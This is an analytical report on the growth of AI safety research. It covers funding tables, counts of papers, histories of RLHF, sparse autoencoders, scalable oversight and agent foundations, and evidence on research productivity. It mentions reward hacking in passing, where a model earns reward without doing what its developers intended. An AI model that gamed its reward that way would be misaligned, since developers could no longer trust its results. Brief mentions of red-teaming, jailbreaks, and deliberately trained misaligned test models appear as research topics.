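| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 | Target for the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Mostly recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimate |
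| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mostly estimates and projections |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, though some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own announcement because Manifund added up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, which also pay for policy work and work on other catastrophic risks.

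Actual payments can be far lower than these figures. By late September 2026, according to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million across all its programmes, including medicine, and had paid out nearly $200 million. Pledges can be even less exact. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years, which is between about €7 million and €17 million a year. Nvidia pledged to provide British research on the safety and security of AI agents with computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

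Manifund runs Trace, a database of grants. *Announcing Trace* put total AI safety funding since 2003 at $2.8 billion, and by November 2026 the total had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund (2026) warns that AI systems assigned most of the subject tags, and that it guessed totals for funders that do not report their grants. Individual grants account for only 9% of the $47 million estimated for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

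Governments became funders mainly from 2023. A genealogy of the field, compiled in 2026 from 323 documented events since 2005, lists $339 million of government money, and its author concludes that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may be right for 2023, when Britain set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce, but not for the next two years, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million. The genealogy lists only $28 million from that funder in 2024 and gives no total for 2025. Much of the government money is also budgeted over several years, as with the 50 million Canadian dollars that Canada set aside for five years.

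Some money labelled as government funding comes from other sources. The genealogy attributes all £27 million of the Alignment Project, an international grant programme, to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI, and other companies, charities and governments also contributed. The first round received over 800 applications and funded 60. A lack of money therefore limited some of these applicants, though these figures don't measure the quality of the rejected proposals.

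The largest gap in these figures is spending inside AI companies. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power in July 2023 and disbanded the team in May 2024. No public accounts show how much the team used. The 90 company researchers in McAleese's estimate would cost $90 million a year if each needed $1 million for salary, overheads and computing. At that price, 350 researchers would cost $350 million, as much as Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Both the headcount and the price are guesses, so company spending could be a small part of the total or the largest part. Investors have also put about $268 million into five AI safety and security start-ups, but they expect a return.

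### Papers

The genealogy's paper counts come from a search of the preprint server arXiv for a set of phrases specific to AI safety, with each matching paper counted once. Such searches miss papers that use other words and include some that use the same phrases in another sense.

Two later counts used language models to read titles and abstracts instead. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, classifies 69,290 papers from ten conferences to examine how safety research treats harm to Black communities. A model first sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. In a second pass, it removed papers that mentioned safety only as a side issue, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. Another 2026 project applied a similar method to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences that are also among those ten.

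The table sets these counts beside staff and money. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Year | Technical staff | Coefficient Giving's commitments, $ million | arXiv | Ten conferences | Three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | – | – | 34 | 26 |
| 2021 | – | – | 351 | – | 31 |
| 2022 | 300 | – | 427 | – | 48 |
| 2023 | – | – | 890 | 160 | 101 |
| 2024 | – | 168 | 2,191 | 580 | 370 |
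| 2025 | 600 | 351 | 3,813 | 1,282 | 744 |
| 2026 | – | over 1,000 expected | – | – | 999 (two conferences so far) |

The number of papers on arXiv doubled in 2023 and grew nearly 2.5-fold in 2024. Both conference counts rose fastest in 2024, growing more than 3.6-fold. Conferences choose papers months after researchers do the work, so a good part of the 2024 increase reflects research from 2023. The acceleration therefore began within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2025, growth slowed to 1.7-fold on arXiv and about twofold at the conferences.

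Silva repeated part of the classification with a model from another company. The two models gave the same answer for 98% of papers on whether to keep them after the first pass, and for 85% on whether the topic was central enough. Chance would produce much of the 85% agreement. Cohen's kappa for that judgment was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The number of safety papers in any year is therefore uncertain, but the curve has the same shape before and after the second pass.

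Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. They filtered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, first with 216 hand-picked keywords and then with a language model. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone and 609 that mixed safety with ethics. Their data did not yet include NeurIPS or ICML for 2025. Silva compared the two classifications and found that they agreed closely on ethics but that the newer one had a narrower safety category.

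These counts are not fully independent. Silva and the project on three conferences both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same categories, so any bias in the models or definitions would affect both. Many conference papers also appear on arXiv. None of the counts covers blog posts or company reports, where some of the field's most distinctive work appears. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 papers deal mainly with AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

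### Why papers grew faster than staff

From 2022 to 2025, the count of AI safety papers grew 8.9-fold on arXiv and 15.5-fold at three conferences, while McAleese's count of technical staff doubled. If the counted staff had written all the arXiv papers, their output would have risen from 1.4 papers per person to 6.4.

A constant undercount of staff cannot explain why the number of papers grew faster than the number of staff. If McAleese had missed half the researchers in both years, the true number would still only have doubled. To match the growth on arXiv, the undercount would have to have become about 4.5 times as large. There is some evidence that it did grow. The project on three conferences searched the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found them in five of nine papers in 2019 but only 150 of 954 in 2026. The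 search misses perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to explain the drop. These organisations produced more papers each year, but people outside them accounted for most of the growth.

Among the papers they collected, Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, of whom just 1,233 had more than one paper in the collection. Most are presumably students or researchers who usually work on something else. They are part of the field's labour supply but would not appear in a list of safety organisations.

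Relabelling is harder to measure. The arXiv search depends on authors' choice of words, so its count would rise if people began to describe old topics as AI safety. The conference classifiers apply a fixed definition to every year and still show faster growth, which suggests that new vocabulary is not the main cause. But a change of subject can also appear as growth under a fixed definition. Under Silva's rules, research on tricking an image classifier counts as reliability, and research on tricking a language model counts as safety. A researcher who moves from the first to the second adds a paper to the safety total even if the methods stay the same. Red-teaming, which means attacking models to find their weaknesses, makes up 19% of Silva's safety papers, so the effect could be large.

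Preprints on learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as companies made these methods a standard part of building chatbots. Many of the people writing these papers would no longer call the work safety research.

Researchers may also be writing more papers each, perhaps with the help of AI. Nobody has measured this for safety researchers, but growth in the wider field gives a rough comparison. The three conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers on all subjects in 2025 as in 2022, because of both higher output and more authors. Safety's share of those papers rose from 1.0% to 6.1%, a factor of 6.3. Multiplied together, these factors give the 15.5-fold increase in safety papers. A general rise in productivity can explain some of the growth in total papers, but not the growth in safety's share, unless safety researchers' productivity rose much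 more than everyone else's.

Lower standards do not explain the larger share either, unless reviewers became especially lenient towards safety papers. The conferences continued to accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, though standards could still have fallen if the average submission got worse.

The attention that followed ChatGPT fits the timing best. It also fits the kind of people who joined, since machine-learning researchers could switch topics within months, while training new specialists takes years. AI ethics had public attention too, but its share of papers at Silva's ten conferences stayed between 5% and 7% from 2020 to 2025, while safety's rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. General concern about AI would probably have raised both. Safety also benefited because chatbots gave researchers a new subject for experiments in interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, which together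 make up 72% of Silva's safety papers.

### Grants and papers by topic

The genealogy's author also claims that money and research attention are "systematically out of sync". The author predicts how many papers each topic would have if it had the same number of papers per grant dollar as all topics combined. Interpretability, the main example, had about $1 million in grants and 37 times as many papers as predicted.

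The $1 million covers only grants that the author could assign to interpretability, out of 79 grants for the whole field. It leaves out company payrolls, although companies have done much of the best-known interpretability work. McAleese lists Anthropic's 40 safety researchers under interpretability. Not all of them work on it, but at a modest $250,000 each they would cost $10 million a year. Adding one year of that to the grants cuts the factor of 37 to about 3.5. Also adding the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, cuts it to 0.6, which would put money ahead of papers. A fair comparison would add payrolls and investments for the other topics too, which would change the average. But the factor is not a measure of neglect, because including a single start-up can reverse the result.

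Other gaps have similar causes. According to the genealogy, evaluations received nothing before 2024 and then $97 million within two years. About $66 million of that is the entire budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and the EU AI Office, which also do other work. Governance seems to have few papers for its funding, but its researchers often publish reports and journal articles that never reach arXiv. Fieldbuilding received $326 million of the recorded grants, and some of that trained people who then worked on interpretability.

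Grants earmarked for interpretability were small, and companies, investors and universities paid for most interpretability work, so a donor who looks only at lists of grants will misjudge which topics lack money. Open Philanthropy's recorded spending on technical safety peaked at $82 million in 2021, and by 2023 it was spending about $46 million on all AI safety work, while the number of AI safety papers on arXiv rose from 351 to 890 over the same two years.

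### Timing and cause

The rise in papers began in 2023, so Coefficient Giving's expansion in 2025 and 2026 did not cause it. The funder's direct grants also cannot account for most of the papers, since only about 120 of the 2,300 in the three-conference count include an acknowledgment of its support.

Earlier grants could still have mattered a great deal. A doctoral student with a grant in 2018 might have published a key method in 2022, and a hundred outsiders might have built on it in 2024 without grants of their own. Counts of papers and dollars would not show that link. They would also show a misleading link if money follows research. Coefficient Giving plans to keep growing as long as it finds projects worth funding, so more researchers with good proposals would lead to more grants. It also cites rapid progress in AI as a reason to spend more, and the same progress gives researchers better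 models to study, so money and papers would rise together even if neither affected the other.

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers gained new models to experiment on, the public and governments began to pay attention, and new organisations started hiring, all at almost the same time. Annual totals cannot separate the effects of these changes, especially when there are only two surveys of staff.

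## Where the main methods of AI safety came from

Unlike annual totals, the history of a single method can show whether the idea, the staff, the money or the AI models came first. AI companies paid for much of the work on human feedback, interpretability and scalable oversight. A small nonprofit led the fourth line of work, agent foundations, which needed no AI models.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

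Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. Most people can recognize a good summary, for example, but cannot define one precisely enough for a computer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between outputs and then scores new outputs.

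Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the method its modern form. The six researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of short video clips from Atari games and robot simulations and asked which clip was better. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the chance that a person prefers the first is assumed to be

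P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

If one clip scored a point higher than another, the reward model predicted that people would prefer it 73% of the time. The researchers adjusted the model to fit people's answers, while a second network learned to earn as much of the predicted reward as possible. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Researchers had been training programs on human ratings or rankings since at least 2011, and the formula Christiano and colleagues used follows a statistical model from 1952. They say that they followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, which had handled only small problems and relied on hand-coded features. Their contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks, using learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016. Training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing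 and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, though the researchers' salaries must have cost far more.

The move to language took longer. In mid-2017 Paul Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype with the language models of the time, but the results did not justify a larger version. Christiano had hoped to have a working version by mid-2018. It came in September 2019, when *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2. The model learned to continue stories in a chosen style from 5,000 comparisons, but when it was trained to summarise with 60,000 comparisons, it mainly learned to copy whole sentences. This was partly because of poor labels. When choosing the best of four summaries, the hired labellers agreed with the researchers only 46% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another about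 60% of the time.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and trained their labellers much more closely. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 and to requests from customers. Their labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

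| Paper | Authors | Largest model | Human feedback for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 6 | Small networks for games and robots | Up to about 5,500 comparisons per task |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 8 | 0.77 billion parameters | 5,000 to 60,000 comparisons per task |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 9 | 6.7 billion | About 65,000 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 20 | 175 billion | Rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts |

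OpenAI paid for the last three projects. Between 2019 and 2022, the number of authors grew 2.5-fold, while the size of the largest model grew more than 200-fold. Training the final version of the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 needed for GPT-3. ChatGPT brought the method to the public in November 2022, five years after the first paper.

By 2026 RLHF had become one of several training stages, and developers had changed much of it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to train on people's choices without a separate reward model. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, developers now use those checks as the reward. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes RLHF as the method for subjective qualities such as helpfulness. The original problem remains, and according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible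 Foundation Models* (2026), the success of these checks has also drawn attention to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. The RLHF stage of the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses the prompts from an older collection of human preferences but not the preferences, and a publicly available reward model does all the scoring.

RLHF would probably not have arrived much sooner if someone had thought of it earlier, since the idea was already several years old in 2017. More staff might have sped it up. GPT-2 came out in February 2019, seven months before Ziegler and colleagues' paper, and GPT-3 came out in May 2020, 22 months before Ouyang and colleagues' paper. If the method had to wait for these models, extra people and money could have saved at most seven months on the first paper and 22 on the second. Part of that time went into building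 software to train large language models, and more engineers could have shared that work. Particular people may have mattered more than the number of staff, as Christiano is an author of all four papers.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers trace a neural network's computations step by step. In March 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing the Circuits articles, which traced how neurons in an image-recognition network combine to detect objects. They found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a list of what each neuron does explains little. The same problem later slowed work on language models.

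"Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 paper from Anthropic, proposed an explanation of how a network can store more features than it has neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. But if only a few features of the text matter at any moment, the network can store many more than 512 by letting their directions overlap slightly. The researchers called this superposition. It implied that the meaningful units are directions spread across many neurons, and that a method for finding sparse combinations might recover them.

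A sparse autoencoder does this. It takes the activity x of a layer, turns it into a longer list of numbers c, and then tries to rebuild x from c. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalizes errors, and the second penalizes the sum of the entries in c, which drives most of them to zero. Each remaining entry represents a feature. One feature they found was active almost only on apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to produce the "s" that often follows.

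The mathematics was much older. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trace the underlying problem to a 1997 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. According to *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), researchers were training sparse autoencoders with the same kind of penalty on images in 2011. Another team applied a related technique to a language model in 2021, but this didn't lead to much similar work. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, who worked at the company Conjecture, were apparently the first to connect sparse autoencoders with superposition, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). Their method worked on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, but worked poorly on real models. In *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, they reported better results on a tiny language model and wrote that they "haven't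 had much time to devote to this project".

Two teams got the method to work on larger models in autumn 2023. The first, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, had five people from EleutherAI, the fellowship programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. They used two free EleutherAI models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Within five weeks, a team of 24 at Anthropic, which paid for the work, published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). A member of the smaller team estimated in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that Anthropic's language model had only about 13 million parameters and a single layer. But Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 800 times as many as the smaller team. It also revived features that had stopped responding during training, which the smaller team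 did not.

Researchers still build on sparse autoencoders, as in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), but they disagree about how much the method reveals. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that features from networks with random weights looked about as interpretable as features from trained ones. Being able to describe a feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned anything. Tests such as removing the apostrophe feature are better evidence.

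Having the idea earlier would have made more difference here than in the case of RLHF. Anthropic's language model was far smaller than GPT-2, so a university laboratory could have trained one like it in 2018, and the mathematical tool already existed. But until 2022 researchers lacked a clear account of why neurons are so hard to interpret, which would have given them a reason to try the tool. More people would have helped too, but probably only by months, since less than a year passed between Sharkey and colleagues' first report and the two papers of 2023. Better AI models did help in one way. Both teams used language models to write and test descriptions of features, so they could score far more features than they could have checked by hand.

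### Scalable oversight

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones, which may become impossible once AI systems do work that their supervisors do not understand. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that judging an argument would be easier than finding the answer. Two other proposals that year used AI assistants, one to split a hard question into easier parts and the other to help people evaluate other systems.

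Only small teams worked on these ideas, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the models of the time were too weak for convincing tests. Christiano had expected debate and splitting questions to produce interesting results on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but later concluded that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He also thinks most methods meant to go beyond RLHF worked poorly on GPT-3 and only began to work on later models.

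The largest commitment came in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. AI systems would help to evaluate other AI systems, and researchers would deliberately train some misaligned models to check that their tests could detect them. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

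Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% each year or most of the 20% in the last year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team received 5% of that amount each year while the company's total doubled annually, the team's share of the total would fall to about 0.6% after three years.

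According to Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, the team never received close to 20% of the computing power, however that figure was interpreted. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, which one source said ruled out its more ambitious ideas. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost influence in the company. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

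The team's best-known result was a December 2023 paper on weak-to-strong generalisation. To imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves, the researchers trained a strong model on the answers of a weaker one, and found that the strong model could outperform the weaker one. The experiment needed two models that were far apart in ability, which few organisations outside the leading companies had in 2023. Research on scalable oversight continued in 2026, and AI systems did some of it, but there was still no documented use in production.

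In this history, Superalignment is the clearest case of computing power being the main limit on progress. The team had a plan, well-known leaders and about 25 staff, but it repeatedly asked for computing power and could not get it. Outside money could not easily have fixed this, because a donor could have paid for chips elsewhere but not for access to OpenAI's unreleased models. Kahn's sources were anonymous, though, and many may have sympathized with the team. Even if they were right about the shortage, nobody knows what the team would have discovered with its full share. By contrast, the idea for debate already existed in 2018, and what it needed most was better models.

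### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the attempt to describe an ideal agent mathematically before anyone builds one. Researchers ask, for example, how an agent should make decisions when other agents can predict it, or how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned from public outreach to this work in 2013 and became its main centre.

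The programme needed little apart from salaries, and MIRI paid for it mainly with donations. It attracted few researchers, and interest fell as large neural networks became the centre of AI research. The 2026 genealogy of the field records hardly any events in agent foundations after 2021. Ouyang and colleagues contrasted their work with this kind of research, calling earlier alignment work "rather abstract" and arguing that experience with real customers shows more quickly what works. They also admitted that their approach has a disadvantage, because present systems do not show the problems that would arise only with superhuman ones.

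In 2024 MIRI shifted its priorities to public communication and policy. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to stop advanced AI development. At the end of the year MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI continued to do some, though "much less than before", according to a member of its communications team.

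MIRI made the decision because it had concluded that too little time was left, not because it lacked money. By its own account at the end of 2024, it had enough in reserve for about two years. More researchers in 2013 might have changed that conclusion, but it is hard to estimate how much they would have helped because nobody knows how difficult the problem is. If the programme had used 100 researcher-years by 2024 and might have needed up to 10,000, another 100 would have about a 15% chance of success under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, provided that a solution exists. Some researchers think that the missing piece is a basic concept, and they see the slow progress as a reason to look for better ideas rather than to stop.

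### Simultaneous discovery

If two groups make the same discovery independently, losing either one would have delayed it very little. The sociologist Robert Merton generalized this point in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (Merton, 1961), arguing that discoveries depend mainly on the state of knowledge, because once the necessary pieces exist, several people tend to put them together. On this view, a lack of good ideas rarely holds back progress. Merton (1963) noted that scholars had repeatedly made the same point over a century and a half, so the theory was an example of what it described. He still thought talent mattered, because an exceptional scientist might single-handedly make a series of discoveries that would otherwise have taken many people.

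A list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out everything discovered only once, and *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) includes this among the criticisms of Merton's view. Merton replied that many single discoveries would have been multiple ones if other researchers had not given up after someone else published. This is plausible but hard to check, because abandoned projects leave few records and discoveries that nobody has made leave none.

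A simple model shows how much the counts can establish. It assumes that the number of people who independently discover an idea follows a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for the number of rare independent events. If the average is m, the chance that nobody discovers the idea is e^(−m), and the chance that exactly one person does is m·e^(−m).

| Average number of discoverers per idea | Never discovered | Discovered once | Discovered twice or more | Share of known discoveries that are multiple |
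|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

In a field where ideas have an average of one discoverer each, 42% of known discoveries would have been made independently by more than one researcher. Even so, doubling the number of researchers would raise the average to two and cut the share of ideas that nobody finds from 37% to 14%. Frequent duplication shows that particular discoverers were replaceable, but extra researchers could still find much that is new.

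In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently come to be cited in place of the same earlier work, and treated these as multiple discoveries. They found support for Merton's main argument but not for the Poisson model, because a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than the model allows. If researchers crowd around the most obvious ideas in this way, many newcomers will repeat what others are doing, and doubling their number will help less than the table shows. However, papers that displace the same work need not contain the same idea, so some of these cases may not be true duplicates.

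The two sparse autoencoder papers came out at nearly the same time, but the teams were not fully independent. Lee Sharkey, who led the 2022 report, was an author of one paper. Trenton Bricken, the first author of the other, had commented on that report, and *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions that Bricken also replicated it at Anthropic. Their timing shows that by 2023 more than one team could finish the work, so losing either team would probably have delayed it by only weeks or months. We can't infer from this how long the field would have waited if nobody had proposed superposition in 2022.

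Someone would probably have applied RLHF to language by about 2020 even without OpenAI's team, though perhaps on smaller models. While Ziegler and colleagues were working on summaries, another group, led by Florian Böhm, trained a reward model on human ratings of summaries and used it for reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues described this as concurrent work. The proposals for scalable oversight are weaker evidence that others would have developed the same methods, because the several that appeared in 2018 came from the same small circle of researchers. Christiano worked on two of them, and Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human feedback, led another.

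### Waiting for capable models

The rival explanation, that safety research had to wait for AI models worth studying, fits RLHF well. The 2017 prototype failed on the language models of the time, GPT-2 learned to copy sentences in 2019, and larger models wrote good summaries a year later. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, the 6.7-billion-parameter model did clearly better than the 1.3-billion-parameter one under the same method. But the same researchers also improved their labels and training procedure, so part of the gain since 2019 came from ordinary research work.

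Debate also fits the explanation, since its inventors had the idea years before they had models that could argue well. Sparse autoencoders don't fit it directly, because they worked on a model smaller than many available in 2019. Better models may still have mattered by giving people a reason to do the work. Few people in 2018 would have spent months studying a tiny language model, because language models did little that seemed dangerous or useful, but after GPT-3 the same study looked like practice for important work.

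If models are the scarce input, safety funders can do little to make methods arrive sooner, because AI companies have far larger budgets and will build the models anyway. But funders can shorten the delay between a new model and the safety method that suits it. The delay matters because people can use a model before that method exists, as they did with GPT-3 before Ouyang and colleagues published theirs. Training staff and preparing software in advance would shorten it, as would early access to unreleased models, which only the companies can grant.

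Safety research can also affect how fast AI advances. RLHF made chatbots more useful, and some critics believe the success of ChatGPT drew billions of dollars into making AI more capable. Christiano guesses that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, and thinks ChatGPT would have been about as successful if its developers had trained it only on examples of good conversations. The dispute matters because a method that makes models safer may also leave less time to prepare for stronger ones.

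### Why successful methods mislead

RLHF and sparse autoencoders are well known because they worked. Suppose 100 projects each start with an old idea, five people and a cheap computer, and three succeed. Histories of those three would make it seem that five people and a cheap computer are enough, although the other 97 projects failed. Finding out what more people would add requires comparing the success rates of projects with five people and projects with fifty. Nobody has collected these rates for AI safety. Agent foundations is one unsuccessful programme to compare with the successful ones, but it differed from them in subject, methods and funding.

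Hindsight also makes ideas look more plentiful than they were. We can easily find the 1997 and 2011 precursors of sparse autoencoders now that we know what to look for. A researcher in 2019 would have seen hundreds of old techniques, with no sign that this one would help to interpret language models. Choosing among existing ideas, which is part of research taste, may have been a scarcer skill than inventing new ones.

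Companies also influence which methods count as successes. They had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF because customers preferred the results and the extra training was inexpensive. A method that made models safer but slower or less helpful might have gone unused, even with an equally good idea and an equally able team behind it.

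## How research productivity changes as other fields grow

Older fields have much longer records than AI safety, and some can measure progress in physical units, such as bushels of corn per acre or transistors per chip. Since about 1970, most of these fields have gained many more researchers, but their progress has not sped up. If the same happens in AI safety, each new researcher will add less than the one before. Whether this happens depends on why research productivity fell in the older fields, and economists disagree about the cause.

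### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers who work on it. If 10 researchers raise crop yields by 2% a year, and 20 researchers later raise them by the same 2%, research productivity has halved. The four economists rarely had a true headcount, so they divided research spending by the average income of male college graduates, which gives the number of such people the budget could have hired. Some of the spending paid for equipment, so the method treats people and money as one input and cannot show which mattered more.

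The best-known case is Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, growing by about 35% a year. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The table gives this and other results from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), an earlier version of the study. The last column shows β, the Jones law exponent that describes how strongly past progress slows further progress, assuming λ is 1.

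| Measure of progress | Period | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold fall | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold fall | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold fall | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | 12-fold fall | 4.5 |
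| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold rise | −0.9 |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per paper | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold fall | – |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold fall | – |
| Years of life saved from heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold fall | – |

Bloom and colleagues used a different method for medicine because figures for spending on each disease are hard to find. They used the number of papers or clinical trials on a disease as the input, and years of life saved as the output. For each published cancer trial, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

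Research productivity can fall steeply because a field has advanced a long way, even if each advance is only slightly harder than the last. Each doubling of chip density raised the number of researchers needed for the next one by only about 15%, but the more than 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014 together account for roughly the whole 18-fold increase in researchers. In contrast, corn yields rose by only about 70% in 40 years, while research productivity fell 52-fold. Companies kept hiring chip researchers because better chips were worth the growing cost. A funder of AI safety could reasonably keep paying for more researchers if the benefits were large enough, even if each researcher achieved less.

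These figures also measure percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In absolute terms, a researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip as one in 1971. It isn't clear which measure suits AI safety. Percentages make sense if the aim is to halve the remaining risk repeatedly. But if researchers have a list of separate problems to solve, a fixed team might solve ten a year indefinitely, and its research productivity in percentage terms would still fall, because ten is a shrinking share of the total solved so far.

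A field's age seems to matter less to its research productivity than whether it keeps getting new tools and new things to study. Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas, and research productivity in cancer rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. But cancer research was already old in 1975. The microchip was little more than a decade old in 1971, and research productivity in microchips still fell. AI safety does keep getting both new tools and new things to study, since each generation of AI models gives researchers new behaviour to examine.

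Some crop research only stops yields from falling as pests adapt. Defences against jailbreaks need similar upkeep as attackers find new methods, and new models can make earlier safety work obsolete. If upkeep takes up more of the field's effort as the field grows, measured progress per researcher will fall even if good ideas are still plentiful.

### Criticism of the measure

If researchers developed better seeds but farmers did not buy them, crop yields would stagnate and research productivity would appear to fall. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* uses this example to argue that research productivity appears to be falling because markets have become worse at rewarding companies with better technology.

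The main evidence for this view comes from patents. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) followed US companies for 45 years and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose on average. The link between a company's patents and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents did not explain declined. According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found a rise of about 50% in patents per dollar since 1977, and a threefold rise in breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

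Patents are a doubtful measure of ideas too. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can affect how many patents companies file, regardless of what their researchers discover. Poor adoption is a weaker explanation for chips than for seeds, because a new chip has its extra transistors as soon as a company makes it.

AI safety has a similar gap between what researchers produce and what people use. The number of papers has grown much faster than the staff of safety organisations, so a measure like the one Fort and colleagues used might show rising productivity. But productivity might have fallen if it is measured by the methods companies adopt. In that case, better incentives for companies would help more than extra researchers.

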